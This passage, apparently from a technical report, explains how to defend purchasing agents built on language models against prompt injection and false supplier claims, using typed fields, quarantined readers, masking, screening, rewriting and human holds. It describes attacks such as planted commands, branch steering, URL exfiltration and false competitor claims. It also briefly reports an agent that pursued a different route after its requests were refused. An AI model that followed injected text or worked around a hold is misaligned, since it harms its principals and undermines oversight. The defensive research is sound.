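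A correct label, like a signature, identifies the source of a claim but doesn't establish that the claim is true. The software can accurately record that a false shipping count came from the supplier. The label helps only because a rule can then require the storeroom's count instead, which isn't possible for claims that have no second source.

Knowing who made a claim can still settle whether they have standing to make it. Louck and colleagues point out that when a publisher says a competitor's package is abandoned, a software registry can't tell whether that's true, but it can look up whether the publisher owns the package.

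## Letting through only values of a fixed type

A provenance label records where a supplier's note came from, but the note can still be any length and contain anything. *Typing* restricts the content by letting a field hold only values of a fixed kind, such as a number, a date or one item from a list. If the field for a purifier's filter accepts only seven grades and "not stated", a supplier can still exaggerate the grade but cannot write a command there.

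Information theory gives the most that a field can carry. If it has *n* permitted values, then

capacity = log₂ *n* bits

A choice among eight values carries at most 3 bits. A 300-character free-text field can carry up to about 1,971 bits (300 × log₂ 95, since an English keyboard can type 95 different characters). That is enough for a complete command and a reason to obey it.

Suppliers write much of what an agent needs as prose, so something has to turn the prose into typed values. A language model can do this, but it has to read any commands the prose contains.

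### A reader without tools

One solution is to assume that the reading model will be fooled, and to give it no power to misuse. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the split on which CaMeL builds, between a privileged model with tools and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has none. A controller, which is ordinary software, gives the privileged model the other's free text only as a sealed variable, to store or display unread. (Willison credits CaMeL with addressing a flaw in the original.)

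An agent that handles only sealed variables can file an invoice but can't decide whether to query it. Willison allowed one exception, for a quarantined model that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the model's answer is one of those categories and then pass it on. Requiring a fixed type extends this exception to other kinds of value.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues worked out on paper how this would apply to ten kinds of assistant. In one example, an agent has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. A separate reader examines each file and answers yes or no to whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, which they could also do by sending a real one, but they can't use the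 file to make the agent open or send other files.

The same design works for product reviews and CVs. Each reader marks one review against categories such as "easy to use", or reduces one CV to years of experience and degree level. Each document needs its own reader, because a single reader that saw ten listings could obey a command in one of them to downgrade the other nine, and every value it returned would still have the right type.

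### A schema for the purifiers

The table shows the fixed types an office might assign to the values in its supplier's listing and invoice. A separate reader processes each document. The marketplace's bound fields bypass the readers and go to the office's software, so the supplier's text can't overwrite them.

| Document | Field | Permitted values | Capacity | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
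| Listing | Unit price | $0.01 to $1,000.00 | 16.6 bits | Leaves out freight |
| Listing | Units in stock | 0 to 999 | 10.0 bits | Stock that doesn't exist |
| Listing | Noise level | 20 to 80 decibels, or "not stated" | 6.0 bits | 35 for a purifier that reaches 55 |
| Listing | Filter grade | Seven grades, or "not stated" | 3.0 bits | A grade too high |
| Listing | Claims a certificate | Yes or no | 1.0 bit | "Yes" from an uncertified supplier |
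| Invoice | Order | One of the office's 16 open orders | 4.0 bits | A larger order than the right one |
| Invoice | Units shipped | 0 to 999 | 10.0 bits | 40, when only 30 have shipped |
| Invoice | Amount due | $0.01 to $10,000.00 | 19.9 bits | $7,200 instead of $5,400 |
| Invoice | Bank account | "Same as record", "different" or "none given" | 1.6 bits | Nothing that redirects the payment |
| Invoice | Subject of the note | One of eight, including "other" | 3.0 bits | The wrong subject |

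Together the ten fields carry about 75 bits, the equivalent of 11 typed characters. A supplier would have to encode even those characters as prices and counts, which nothing prompts the acting model to decode. The numbers need upper limits because a whole number of unlimited length could encode an entire written message.

The schema has a different effect on each of the three ways the invoice could mislead the agent. The free-text note might contain an instruction to skip the comparison with the order. A reader that works properly files this under "other", which sends the invoice to a person. Even a reader that follows the instruction can return only one of eight subjects, none of which switches off the comparison. The note might also imitate a marketplace record with a "verified" bank account, but the schema has no field for one, and the payment software gets the verified account from the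 marketplace. If the supplier falsely states that forty purifiers have shipped, however, the schema lets the number 40 through unchanged.

The bank account field requires an extra step. The reader copies the account number from the invoice, ordinary software compares it with the supplier's record, and the acting model receives only the result. A compromised reader could hide a change of account by miscopying the number, but the money would still go to the account on record.

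### What three agents gained and lost

In *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) measured how restricting data types affected three agents. The acting model could receive only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and items from preset lists.

| Agent | Model | What the acting model received | Tasks completed, untyped | Tasks completed, typed | Attack success, untyped | Attack success, typed |
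|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | Two scores for each review | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | Proposed time slots | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | Claude Sonnet 4 | A file number and line numbers | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The shopping agent handled 500 requests in a simulated store. The attacker added a command to one review of the right product, telling the agent to leave the page and buy something else. In the typed version, a reader scored each review for relevance and for how strongly it supported the product, and the agent used the median scores.

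Medians limit the damage from a few fake reviews. Suppose five honest reviews score 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, and an attacker adds four that score 0. The mean falls from 7.8 to 4.3, but the median falls only from 8 to 7. An attacker who controls most of the reviews can still set the median. Jacob and colleagues consider that unlikely, although the paid networks that promote products to AI search engines suggest that some sellers would try. The design converts only the reviews, so the test doesn't show how well an agent shops when it can't read the sellers' own descriptions.

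The scheduling agent's success rate did not fall, because it needs only a time slot to arrange a meeting. The other party's description of the meeting went into the calendar as a sealed variable. The bug-fixing agent learned where a fault was but not what users had said about it, and its success rate fell by 35 percentage points.

### When the agent needs the prose

A purchasing agent has the same problem when a buyer cares about something the schema leaves out, such as whether the purifier fits an existing wall bracket. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest first asking a model to propose relevant categories. If the acting model proposes them from the principal's request, before any reader opens a listing, the supplier can't influence the choice of fields, but the schema will still omit facts that nobody thought to ask about.

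*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the rule by letting the reader send short free-text hints, limited to 100 characters in the bug-fixing tests. The reader sees the acting model's work so far, so a hint only has to supply what is missing for the next step. With GPT-5.2, the agent fixed 62.5% of 232 bugs, compared with 61.2% for an unprotected agent, and the success rate of ordinary injections fell from 97.0% to zero. The typed agent's 14.6% came from a different model, so the two designs can be compared only roughly.

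A hundred characters can carry about 657 bits, and a stronger attack exploited that capacity. The attacker searched for hints that might persuade the acting model, then planted a command telling the reader to copy one out. The reader complied every time. A detector screened the hints, but some got past it in 57 of the 232 cases. The acting model carried out the attack in 11 of those 57, an overall success rate of 4.7%. When the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, no attack succeeded, so chance seems to have played a large part. In a separate test with limits from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints made the agent more useful but also easier to attack.

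### Translating another agent's messages

A negotiation is harder to restrict to values of fixed types than a listing is, because the other side can answer questions, apply pressure and change its approach. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates each incoming message into a closed format before the user's assistant sees it.

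In their example, a travel agent offers two Berlin hotels, praises the spa at one, and asks for the user's employer because a corporate rate could save 15–20%. The translation has three steps:

1. A language model converts the message into named fields, such as price per night and star rating.
2. Ordinary software deletes every field that isn't in the schema and every value of the wrong type. The €145 price survives. The request for the employer's name and the talk of savings do not, because the schema has no fields for them.
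3. The software replaces the hotels' names with "hotel_1" and "hotel_2", and restores the real names in the assistant's replies.

The first step can go wrong without letting a command through, because the software in the second step doesn't interpret language.

Writing such a schema by hand would be tedious, so the researchers had a model draft one for each domain. They gave it only honest conversations, since conversations that contained attacks could have led it to add fields that honest business doesn't need. The schemas had between 112 and 217 fields.

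They tested the system on simulated conversations in which the other agent tried to override the user's preferences, delete existing plans or trigger unauthorised actions. The table gives the results for travel planning. "Coverage" is the share of required items, such as transport and lodging, that the final plan included.

| Model | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected | Coverage, unprotected | Coverage, protected |
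|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.4% | 1.1% | 94.3% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 2.3% | 90.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 3.3% | 95.4% | 97.0% |

A second firewall also limited what the protected assistants could learn about their own users. But with GPT-5, translation alone reduced attack success to 1.1%, so translation probably accounts for most of the protection. Three of the four models covered more of the plan with the firewalls on, perhaps because sales talk no longer distracted them.

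About three quarters of the attacks that still succeeded were upsells, mostly of insurance. The other agent offered a real product that the user hadn't asked for, and the offer fitted the schema. Allowing only fixed types removes the sales pitch, but the assistant still has to judge whether its user wants the product.

### Well-typed and false

Converting a claim to a fixed type doesn't make it better evidence. If 80% of uncertified suppliers would write "certified" in a description, roughly as many would answer "yes" in a certificate field. Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that invented prices and ratings pass their checks. They add that removing the sales talk may make a false offer harder to spot, because the assistant loses cues that the offer might be false. They suggest comparing numbers with trusted sources and flagging implausible ones, such as €30 a night for a five-star hotel in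 central Paris.

Capacity in bits also doesn't measure the money at stake. If the office's agent pays in full whenever the answer to "has everything shipped?" is yes, a dishonest supplier can get the full payment by controlling that one bit.

*Branch steering* exploits this weakness. An agent's plan often contains branches, such as "if the order is complete, pay in full; otherwise, pay for what has arrived". The attacker uses false information, rather than added instructions, to make the agent take the wrong branch of its own plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that operate websites by looking at the screen. Using separate models for planning and reading barely helped, as attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against an agent built this way and 94.4% of the time against an ordinary one.

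Their remedy sets limits for each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. The planning model specifies which sites and tools each branch may use and which values it may send. A critical value must come from the user or a source the plan authorises, and if neither can supply it, the agent asks the user. Ordinary software then checks every outgoing request. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against this design, and it kept 97% of the usefulness of the plain two-model agent. In the purifier example, the branch that pays in full could require the storeroom's count, regardless of the invoice.

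The high success rates may overstate the danger to an agent that works with typed records. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which identified branch steering, found that plans for operating a screen need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for using structured tools. An invoice agent therefore gives an attacker fewer branches to exploit.

### Names, codes and links

Some necessary values, such as a hotel's name, are text that no list can contain in advance. Replacing the name with "hotel_1" stops it from carrying a command to the agent, but also prevents the agent from using what it knows about the hotel's reputation. If the principal asks for a particular brand, software outside the model has to match the name. Outgoing messages also contain the real name, so a command hidden in a supplier's name could reach a colleague's assistant when the agent sends that colleague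 a purchase order.

Length limits help less than they seem to. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest formatting rules such as a 30-character limit on function names in third-party software, and they judge that an injection is unlikely to survive such rules if they are strict. But 30 letters, digits and underscores can carry about 179 bits, which is more than twice as much as the whole purifier schema and enough for a short command.

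The office can keep certificate numbers away from the acting model by having software look them up in the issuer's register and return "valid", "invalid" or "not found". The software should also check that the certificate belongs to this supplier and product, because a genuine number copied from a competitor would otherwise return "valid".

Links are riskier because opening one has an effect. Willison points out that an attacker can get an assistant to build a web address that contains private data. If the user clicks the link, the data goes to the attacker. If the address belongs to an image, displaying the image sends the data without a click. The software should therefore allow only addresses that match an approved list, since checking that an address is well-formed doesn't prevent this.

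The reader can also leak any private data it has. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example in which a compromised reader copies a user's private notes into an email reply, and the plan then sends that reply as intended. If the reader receives only the supplier's invoice, it has no private notes to copy.

### Product feeds and electronic invoices

Businesses already exchange much of this data in typed fields. Google's specification for merchants' product files permits only a few values each for availability and condition, and requires the price to be a number with a currency code. The European standard for electronic invoices, EN 16931, uses codes for the currency and the invoice type, and has separate fields for dates and amounts.

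Both formats also include free text. Google allows 150 characters for a product's title and 5,000 for its description, and the invoice standard has text fields for notes, payment terms and item descriptions. Similarly, a server in the Model Context Protocol uses a yes-or-no field to indicate whether a tool only reads data, but describes the tool in prose, which can contain planted commands.

These formats don't ensure that their typed fields are true, either. International bank account numbers contain two check digits that catch most typing errors, but a thief's account number also has correct check digits.

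Free text did little harm in conventional software, which can store or print a 5,000-character description without acting on it. An agent that loads the whole record into its acting model loses most of the protection the typed fields could offer. The office's software should instead check each typed value and pass it on directly, and send only the titles, descriptions and notes to a reader.

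## Screening, masking and holding back counterparty text

A reader that returns only typed values works until the agent needs something the schema left out, such as why a shipment is late. The office then has to decide whether to mask the supplier's own words, screen them, rewrite them or hold them for a person. These are all forms of *quarantine*, which means keeping counterparty text away from the model that decides or acts until something has screened, masked or reduced it.

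| Treatment | What goes in | What the acting model gets | What happens to honest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | A page with its untrusted regions labelled | Blanks, and typed answers to its questions | It counts only if the agent asks about it |
| Screening | The text | The same text, or nothing | It disappears if the screen wrongly flags it |
| Rewriting | The text | A new version | It may lose figures and exact wording |
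| Holding | The text and the action the agent proposes | Nothing until a person decides | It arrives late |

The last column describes the *benign cost*, the share of honest cases in which a defence changes or blocks what the agent would have done. Most suppliers are honest, so a defence with a small benign cost can still affect more suppliers than the attacks do.

### Masking the parts of a page that others wrote

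*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes masking for agents that operate websites by looking at the screen. Before the agent sees a page, software replaces each untrusted region with a box that shows only an identifier, such as "merchant-name:3". The menus, buttons and layout stay visible. If the agent needs something from a box, it asks a question and specifies whether the answer should be yes or no, a number, a date, or one of up to ten options. A quarantined model reads the hidden text and returns an answer of that type. The agent can therefore decide what to ask while it works, which a fixed schema doesn't allow.

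In the main tests, the website's owner labels the untrusted regions. This takes little work, since 15 to 30 rules per site were enough for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. For sites without labels, a model can infer which regions are untrusted from the page's structure. The model is given the length of each passage but none of the words, so the text can't influence the labelling. Of the kinds of region that either the model or the researchers marked as untrusted, the model missed none on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab.

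If every label is right and the site's owner is honest, masking keeps all untrusted text from the agent, so an injection can't reach it, however it is worded. The researchers planted injections with 12 different goals on a GitLab site. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an unprotected agent, 8% against one with a warning in its prompt, and never against one that used masking. When the researchers mislabelled the region containing the injection as trusted, the success rate was 6%, which is within the margin of error of the rate for the warning alone.

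Three agents completed about as many of 100 honest tasks on ten purpose-built sites with masking as without it, but at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. A few kinds of task on GitLab needed free text, such as a contributor's email address. For those, the user could approve each extracted passage before the agent saw it.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the typed answers are true. Suppose an agent looks for one project in a list of masked names. It asks whether each entry is the right one and acts on the first yes. An attacker whose entry fools the reading model gets chosen. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the entries and treating two yeses as a sign of tampering. This would also suit an agent searching for a supplier among similar names.

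The assumption that the site owner is honest is a bigger problem for a purchasing agent. The researchers count "official product listings and descriptions" as trusted content. This does no harm on a marketplace, because the marketplace owns the site and can mask whatever its sellers write. For this reason, the researchers treated hotels' names and descriptions on Booking.com as untrusted. But on a supplier's own website, the owner is the counterparty. The agent would see the supplier's full description of its purifier, and the supplier would decide which regions to label.

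Nikolić and colleagues suggest using masking on a list of trusted domains, with weaker defences elsewhere. A purchasing agent's list should leave out the website of any party it is dealing with, however reputable, because even a company that would never plant an injection wants to sell its purifiers. The agent's own software would have to mask everything on such a site, including the button labels, which would leave the agent little to navigate by. Ordering through a marketplace or sending the pages to a typed reader is more practical.

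### Screening agent cards in three layers

A screen lets text through unchanged or stops it. SECCARD, which Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built for agent cards, checks a card before the hiring agent reads it:

1. Ordinary software checks the card against the protocol's schema, which has eight required fields. This removes error pages and other files that aren't agent cards.
2. A set of fixed rules adds up points for warning signs, such as command-like phrases, unsupported performance figures, invisible characters, suspicious web addresses, and skills that don't fit the agent's description. A card with fewer than 3 points is benign, one with 3 to 7 is suspicious, and one with 8 or more is malicious.
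3. A language model with no tools or memory reads the name, description, skills and links, and gives one of the same three verdicts.

The card that declared its agent "should be the top recommendation" shows why the third layer is useful. The rules rated it only suspicious because it was worded like advertising, but model judges rated it malicious. The judge reads at most 6 kilobytes of a card, enough to cover over 95% of the cards in the survey. The hiring agent should receive the same shortened text, or an attacker could put a command after the cut-off.

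SECCARD leaves each user to decide how to combine the verdicts, and it reports results for the model judge by itself. One test used 60 benign cards from the web and ten altered versions of each, one for each kind of attack. The best judge, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%). With so few originals, the true rate of false flags could be as high as about 9%. On 260 synthetic cards, the share caught ranged from 92.3% with GPT-5.5 to 25.8% with Mistral Nemo, although every judge had the same prompt.

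The cards that companies had published are a better guide to how much these defenses harm benign cases. Reviewers had judged 282 of the survey's 310 valid cards benign and the other 28 suspicious or malicious. The table counts those 28 as bad.

| Judge | Bad cards caught, of 28 | Benign cards stopped, of 282 | Benign cards stopped for each bad one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 0.1 |
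| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 0.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24 | 48 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28 | 80 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 27 | 124 | 4.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 4.6 |
| Phi-4 | 28 | 131 | 4.7 |

GPT-5.5 stopped roughly one honest party for every two bad cards it caught. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a better ratio but caught only 68.8% of the altered cards, so it may miss attacks that are rare on the web today. The table also overstates how well all the judges performed, because 27 of the 28 cards counted as bad were only suspicious, and some of their publishers may be honest.

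The ratio also depends on how common bad cards are. If *q* is the share of cards that are bad, *r* the share of bad cards caught and *f* the share of benign cards stopped, then

benign cards stopped for each bad one caught = *f*(1 − *q*) / (*rq*)

In the survey, *q* was 9%. If only one card in 1,000 were bad, GPT-5.5 would stop 56 honest parties for each bad card it caught. Even with its better rates from the altered cards, it would stop about 18.

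Reviewers and judges assessed only the text of the card and did not test the agent it described. A card that falsely claims a modest, plausible skill would pass, with or without a valid signature from its publisher.

### How often screens stop honest text

Screens for web pages have the same trouble with rare attacks. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.09 million pages that a commercial browser agent's filters had marked as possible injections. When three models voted on each page, only 5.3% were judged to contain an instruction meant to divert an agent, so the filters had marked about 18 harmless pages for each real injection.

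Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. When the researchers asked current models to screen test pages, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of these models but wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages, depending on the page's format. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. The researchers also trained a small detector on pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection. It beat both models overall and wrongly flagged 1% to 7% of harmless pages, but it had the advantage of training on the same collection that supplied the test pages.

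Paired examples also helped in a study of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and send suspicious text to a slower check (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*). Standard probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless passages that looked like injections. Adding such passages to the training data cut this to between 3% and 16%.

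An office can measure for itself how often a detector would stop honest tasks, and it doesn't need to stage any attacks to do so. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, replayed the correct tool calls for two sets of simulated tasks and ran fifteen detectors on the honest results. PIGuard flagged the message "Password updated." as an injection with full confidence. It would have stopped 59.8% of the honest tasks in the first set, while the best detector, from Horizon-Labs, would have stopped none.

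For the second set, Liu planted injections in product names, which marketplace sellers write. With thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms, the Horizon-Labs detector caught 82.2% of the injections in the first set and all of them in the second. Another detector, Prismor, caught 72.2% in the first set and 15.2% in the second. False-alarm rates were much more consistent between the two sets, so an office that tests a detector on its own past invoices can learn how often it will wrongly flag honest suppliers, but not how many attacks it will catch.

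Screening text in a separate step is worthwhile even if the same model does both the screening and the main task. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, when a model had followed an injection on a page, it flagged that page about 74% of the time if its only task was to look for injections. However, the attacks were fixed and not tuned to a particular screen.

### Rewriting removes more facts than commands

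A rewriter produces a new version of the supplier's text, meant to keep the facts and drop the commands. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) tested this on 122 tasks built on real documents, including company filings and federal regulations. Each document contained an added instruction in the same professional style as the rest. An unprotected agent followed 25.4% of these instructions. After a plain rewrite, it followed 24.6%, one fewer out of 122, while the share of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 91.8% to 82.8%.

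The rewriting model kept the instructions because they read like part of the document, and it often dropped the figures. In one filing, a segment's sales had risen by $116.9 million to $380.1 million, which the rewrite reduced to substantial revenue growth. A purifier listing could lose its airflow and filter efficiency figures in the same way, which would hurt a supplier with good figures and help one with none.

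PARSE is a more selective rewriter. A model first scores how far the whole document reads as a set of directions. Documents below 0.5, which were 59% of the total, get a plain rewrite. For the others, a model lists the facts and scores each sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be an injected command:

- below 0.3, the sentence stays as it is;
- from 0.3 to 0.6, a second model rewrites it lightly;
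- from 0.6 upwards, that model neutralises it.

A checker then confirms that every listed fact is still there, and orders one more attempt if any is missing.

PARSE cut the attack success rate to 15.6%, and the agent completed 86.9% of its legitimate tasks. The improvement is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven defences Pai compared. Spotlighting, a simpler method that puts markers around the document, cut the rate to 18.9%, and the agent completed 92.6% of its tasks. PARSE stopped four more attacks out of 122 than spotlighting did, so spotlighting looks like the better choice for most offices.

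The scores distinguished commands from ordinary prose. Sentences from the planted instructions averaged 0.41 and legitimate ones 0.02, even when the legitimate ones contained words such as "shall" and "must". But only 42% of the planted sentences reached 0.6. Most documents receive the plain rewrite, which had almost no effect on attacks by itself.

Pai points out that an attacker who knows the design could phrase an instruction as a fact, because PARSE preserves facts. A premise attack gets through for the same reason. If an invoice falsely states that all forty purifiers have shipped, a faithful rewriter must repeat the claim.

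Other methods delete text instead of rewording it. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes removing sentences that conflict with the principal's request or read as commands. This leaves figures in the remaining sentences unchanged, but it could remove an honest supplier's installation steps. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), a model specifies the expected data and format before each tool call, then extracts only that data from the result. Deleting whole descriptions is simpler, but it changes some agents' choices among honest sellers.

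The office should keep the original text whichever method it uses, because a cleaned-up version no longer shows that the supplier tried to command the agent.

### Why a person can't check everything

Holding suspicious text for a person to review becomes less reliable when there are too many requests, because people stop paying attention. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's tests, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, and an invoice is easier to judge than a computer command. Still, an accounts clerk would probably also miss more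 as the requests added up.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect of this fatigue. After *n* reviews, a reviewer who can handle *C* of them before tiring makes the right decision with probability

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

In Turan's simulation, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 is 100% reliable for the first 25 reviews and 60% reliable by the 45th. In a test on 125 actions with a capacity of 50, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, and 22% got through when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 72%. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the exact figures should be given little weight. The simulation also suggests that a supplier could exploit fatigue by sending dozens of odd but harmless notes before the invoice that matters, which the reviewer may then approve without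 reading.

The screen's false-alarm rate determines whether holding back flagged texts is practical. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 listings and notes a year, 100 of which contain injections. If the screen flagged 1% of honest texts and caught 82% of injections, the agent would hold back 181 texts a year, less than one per working day. If the screen flagged 15% of honest texts, the agent would hold back 1,485 honest texts a year, or about six per working day.

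### A workable holding rule

The office can cut the number further by holding actions instead of text. If a flagged description could only affect which listing the agent looks at first, the agent can ignore the prose and compare typed fields, and nobody has to review anything. A hold is worth someone's time when both of these are true:

- the action is hard to undo or would reveal confidential information;
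- it depends on counterparty text that the screen flagged, or on a value that contradicts the office's records.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, likewise recommends stronger checks for actions that are hard to reverse. For the purifier order, the rule would work as follows:

| What happens | What the agent does | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
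| The screen flags one of many listings | Compares it by typed fields only | Nobody |
| The screen flags an invoice note, but the amount and account match the office's records | Pays, and files the note unread | Accounts staff, in a weekly batch |
| The invoice gives a new bank account | Holds the payment | Accounts staff, who call the number on file |
| The screen flags the card of an agent that would receive confidential plans | Sends nothing, and looks for another agent | The employee responsible for the plans |

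The reviewer needs access to evidence that the supplier didn't write, such as the storeroom's count. The approval request should also show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval request had shown a command without its effect on the files. A useful request would read "Pay $5,400 to an account that is not on file". Ordinary software should write this text from the proposed payment and the office's records, because an agent misled by a false note would repeat it in its summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a warning from Google DeepMind about attacks designed to give reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

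Reviewers often need more options than approving or rejecting an action. The Singapore document describes an Amazon service that also lets the reviewer change an action's details before it runs, so a clerk could correct forty units to thirty and release the payment. The document also calls for an explicit, recorded decision before the agent resumes.

While the text is held, the agent can do anything that doesn't depend on it and is easy to undo. It can compare other suppliers, ask this one for the missing facts in typed form, and pay its other invoices. It should not look for another way to do what the hold blocks. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. Software should therefore attach the hold to the supplier and the purpose of the payment, so that the agent can't replace a blocked bank transfer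 with a card payment.

### Deadlines and appeals

British law on suspicious payments offers a model for limiting holds. Since October 30, 2024, a bank has been able to delay certain payments if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer (Regulation Tomorrow, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, 2024). It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day and may delay the payment no longer than necessary. The official memorandum, published by Better Regulation, puts the maximum at a further 72 hours. The bank must tell the payer about the delay and the reasons for it, according to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*. Under the regulations (HM Treasury, 2024), the bank is also liable for any charges and interest the delay causes its customer, whether or not the payment goes through.

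These rules protect the payer, but in a purchase the honest party waiting for a decision is usually the supplier. The office should tell the supplier about the hold within a day, using the contact details on file. The consumer group Which? noted in its comments on the draft British rules that banks would have to say what information or action would release a payment, and asked for this to be more useful in practice. The office's notice should similarly name the field that caused the hold and say what would resolve it. It shouldn't quote the words that triggered the screen, because an attacker could use them to write a version that passes.

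The supplier could then resend the invoice without the note, provide evidence, or ask for a second reviewer, who could reach a different decision because risk is partly a matter of judgement. In Turan's test, agreement between three simulated reviewers was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the appeal succeeds, the office should pay any late fee and let that exact text through in future, but screen it again if the supplier edits it. If nobody decides within 72 hours, the case should go to a more senior person. The payment should never go to the new account by default.

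A hold should also affect only the passage that caused it and whoever wrote that passage. Otherwise a competitor could put an obvious injection in a review on an honest supplier's page, and the office's screen would remove the supplier from consideration.

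## Claims about competitors and the right to make them

A dishonest competitor can write a false statement about an honest supplier in its own listing, without altering the supplier's page. A screen for commands won't remove the statement because it isn't a command. Louck and colleagues tested this kind of premise attack on agents that choose software packages from public registries, where publishers write their own descriptions.

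In their main example, a user asks an agent to add one package for managing network connections. The agent finds two candidates, which describe the same features in the same words. The registry supplies these bound fields:

| | connreef | poolwarden |
|---|---|---|
| Last release | August 27, 2026 | June 11, 2025 |
| Weekly downloads | 4,210,000 | 61,000 |
| Marked as deprecated | No | No |

The fields favour connreef. But poolwarden's publisher has added a sentence falsely stating that poolwarden is connreef's maintained successor, that connreef's development is frozen, and that connreef's recent releases are only security fixes to an old version. The agent acknowledges that poolwarden's last release is older, but installs it anyway because the description "makes clear it is the maintained successor". The claim about security fixes explains away connreef's recent releases, which might otherwise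 have exposed the lie.

The publisher used its own account, hid nothing and gave no command. It only had to read the public registry and edit its own entry. A purifier supplier could do the same by writing that a competitor has discontinued its best model.

### Three checks that give the right answer and admit the claim

Louck and colleagues read twelve published defences closely and found that each checks where a text came from, how much it influenced the agent, or whether the resulting action serves the user's goal.

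Origin checks, such as CaMeL's labels, correctly record that the description came from poolwarden's publisher through the registry. The user asked for "one dependency" without naming it, so the name has to come from the registry. A policy that allows only names supplied by the user would block the task, and allowing names from the registry would let poolwarden through.

Checks on influence look for actions that outside text caused. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, describe a system that tests every tool call before it runs:

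1. A language model rewrites the outside text to weaken its pull on the agent while keeping the facts. For example, a sentence telling the reader to send a report becomes a neutral remark that the text recommends sending it.
2. The agent chooses its next step again, with the same record of past actions but the rewritten text.
3. If the same call appears, it runs. If the agent calls the same tool with different details, another model judges whether the original call fits the user's task. If the agent doesn't call that tool at all, the software blocks the original call.

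The second run is a practical substitute for a quantity the software can't measure directly:

control effect = log P(call | original text) − log P(call | text that informs but doesn't steer)

If a hidden command makes a payment 100 times more likely, the control effect is large and the payment will probably not appear in the second run. In tests by He and colleagues, AttriGuard stopped every standard injection, but it lost about 3% of honest tasks and doubled the amount of text processed. Attackers who knew the design and could refine their wording succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

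AttriGuard keeps statements of fact, including false ones, so in the second run the agent again reads that connreef is frozen and again chooses poolwarden. He et al. give the example of a user who tells an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page may determine which of them gets the email, so AttriGuard is meant to stop only attempts to do something else, such as emailing Carol. The user in the package example likewise let the agent choose either package.

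Judging descriptions by their influence alone produces false positives. When Louck and colleagues used this test, they flagged every honest case as well as every attack, because honest descriptions are also supposed to influence the choice.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) isolated this problem with 24 matched cases in *Influence Is Not Authority*. In one, a user asks for a transfer to Alice. The researchers kept the transfer identical and changed only whether Alice's account number came from the user or from a legitimate banking tool. They scored how strongly outside text supported each action. Getting the number from the tool made the honest action look more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, this change shifted the score more than sending the money to an unauthorised recipient did.

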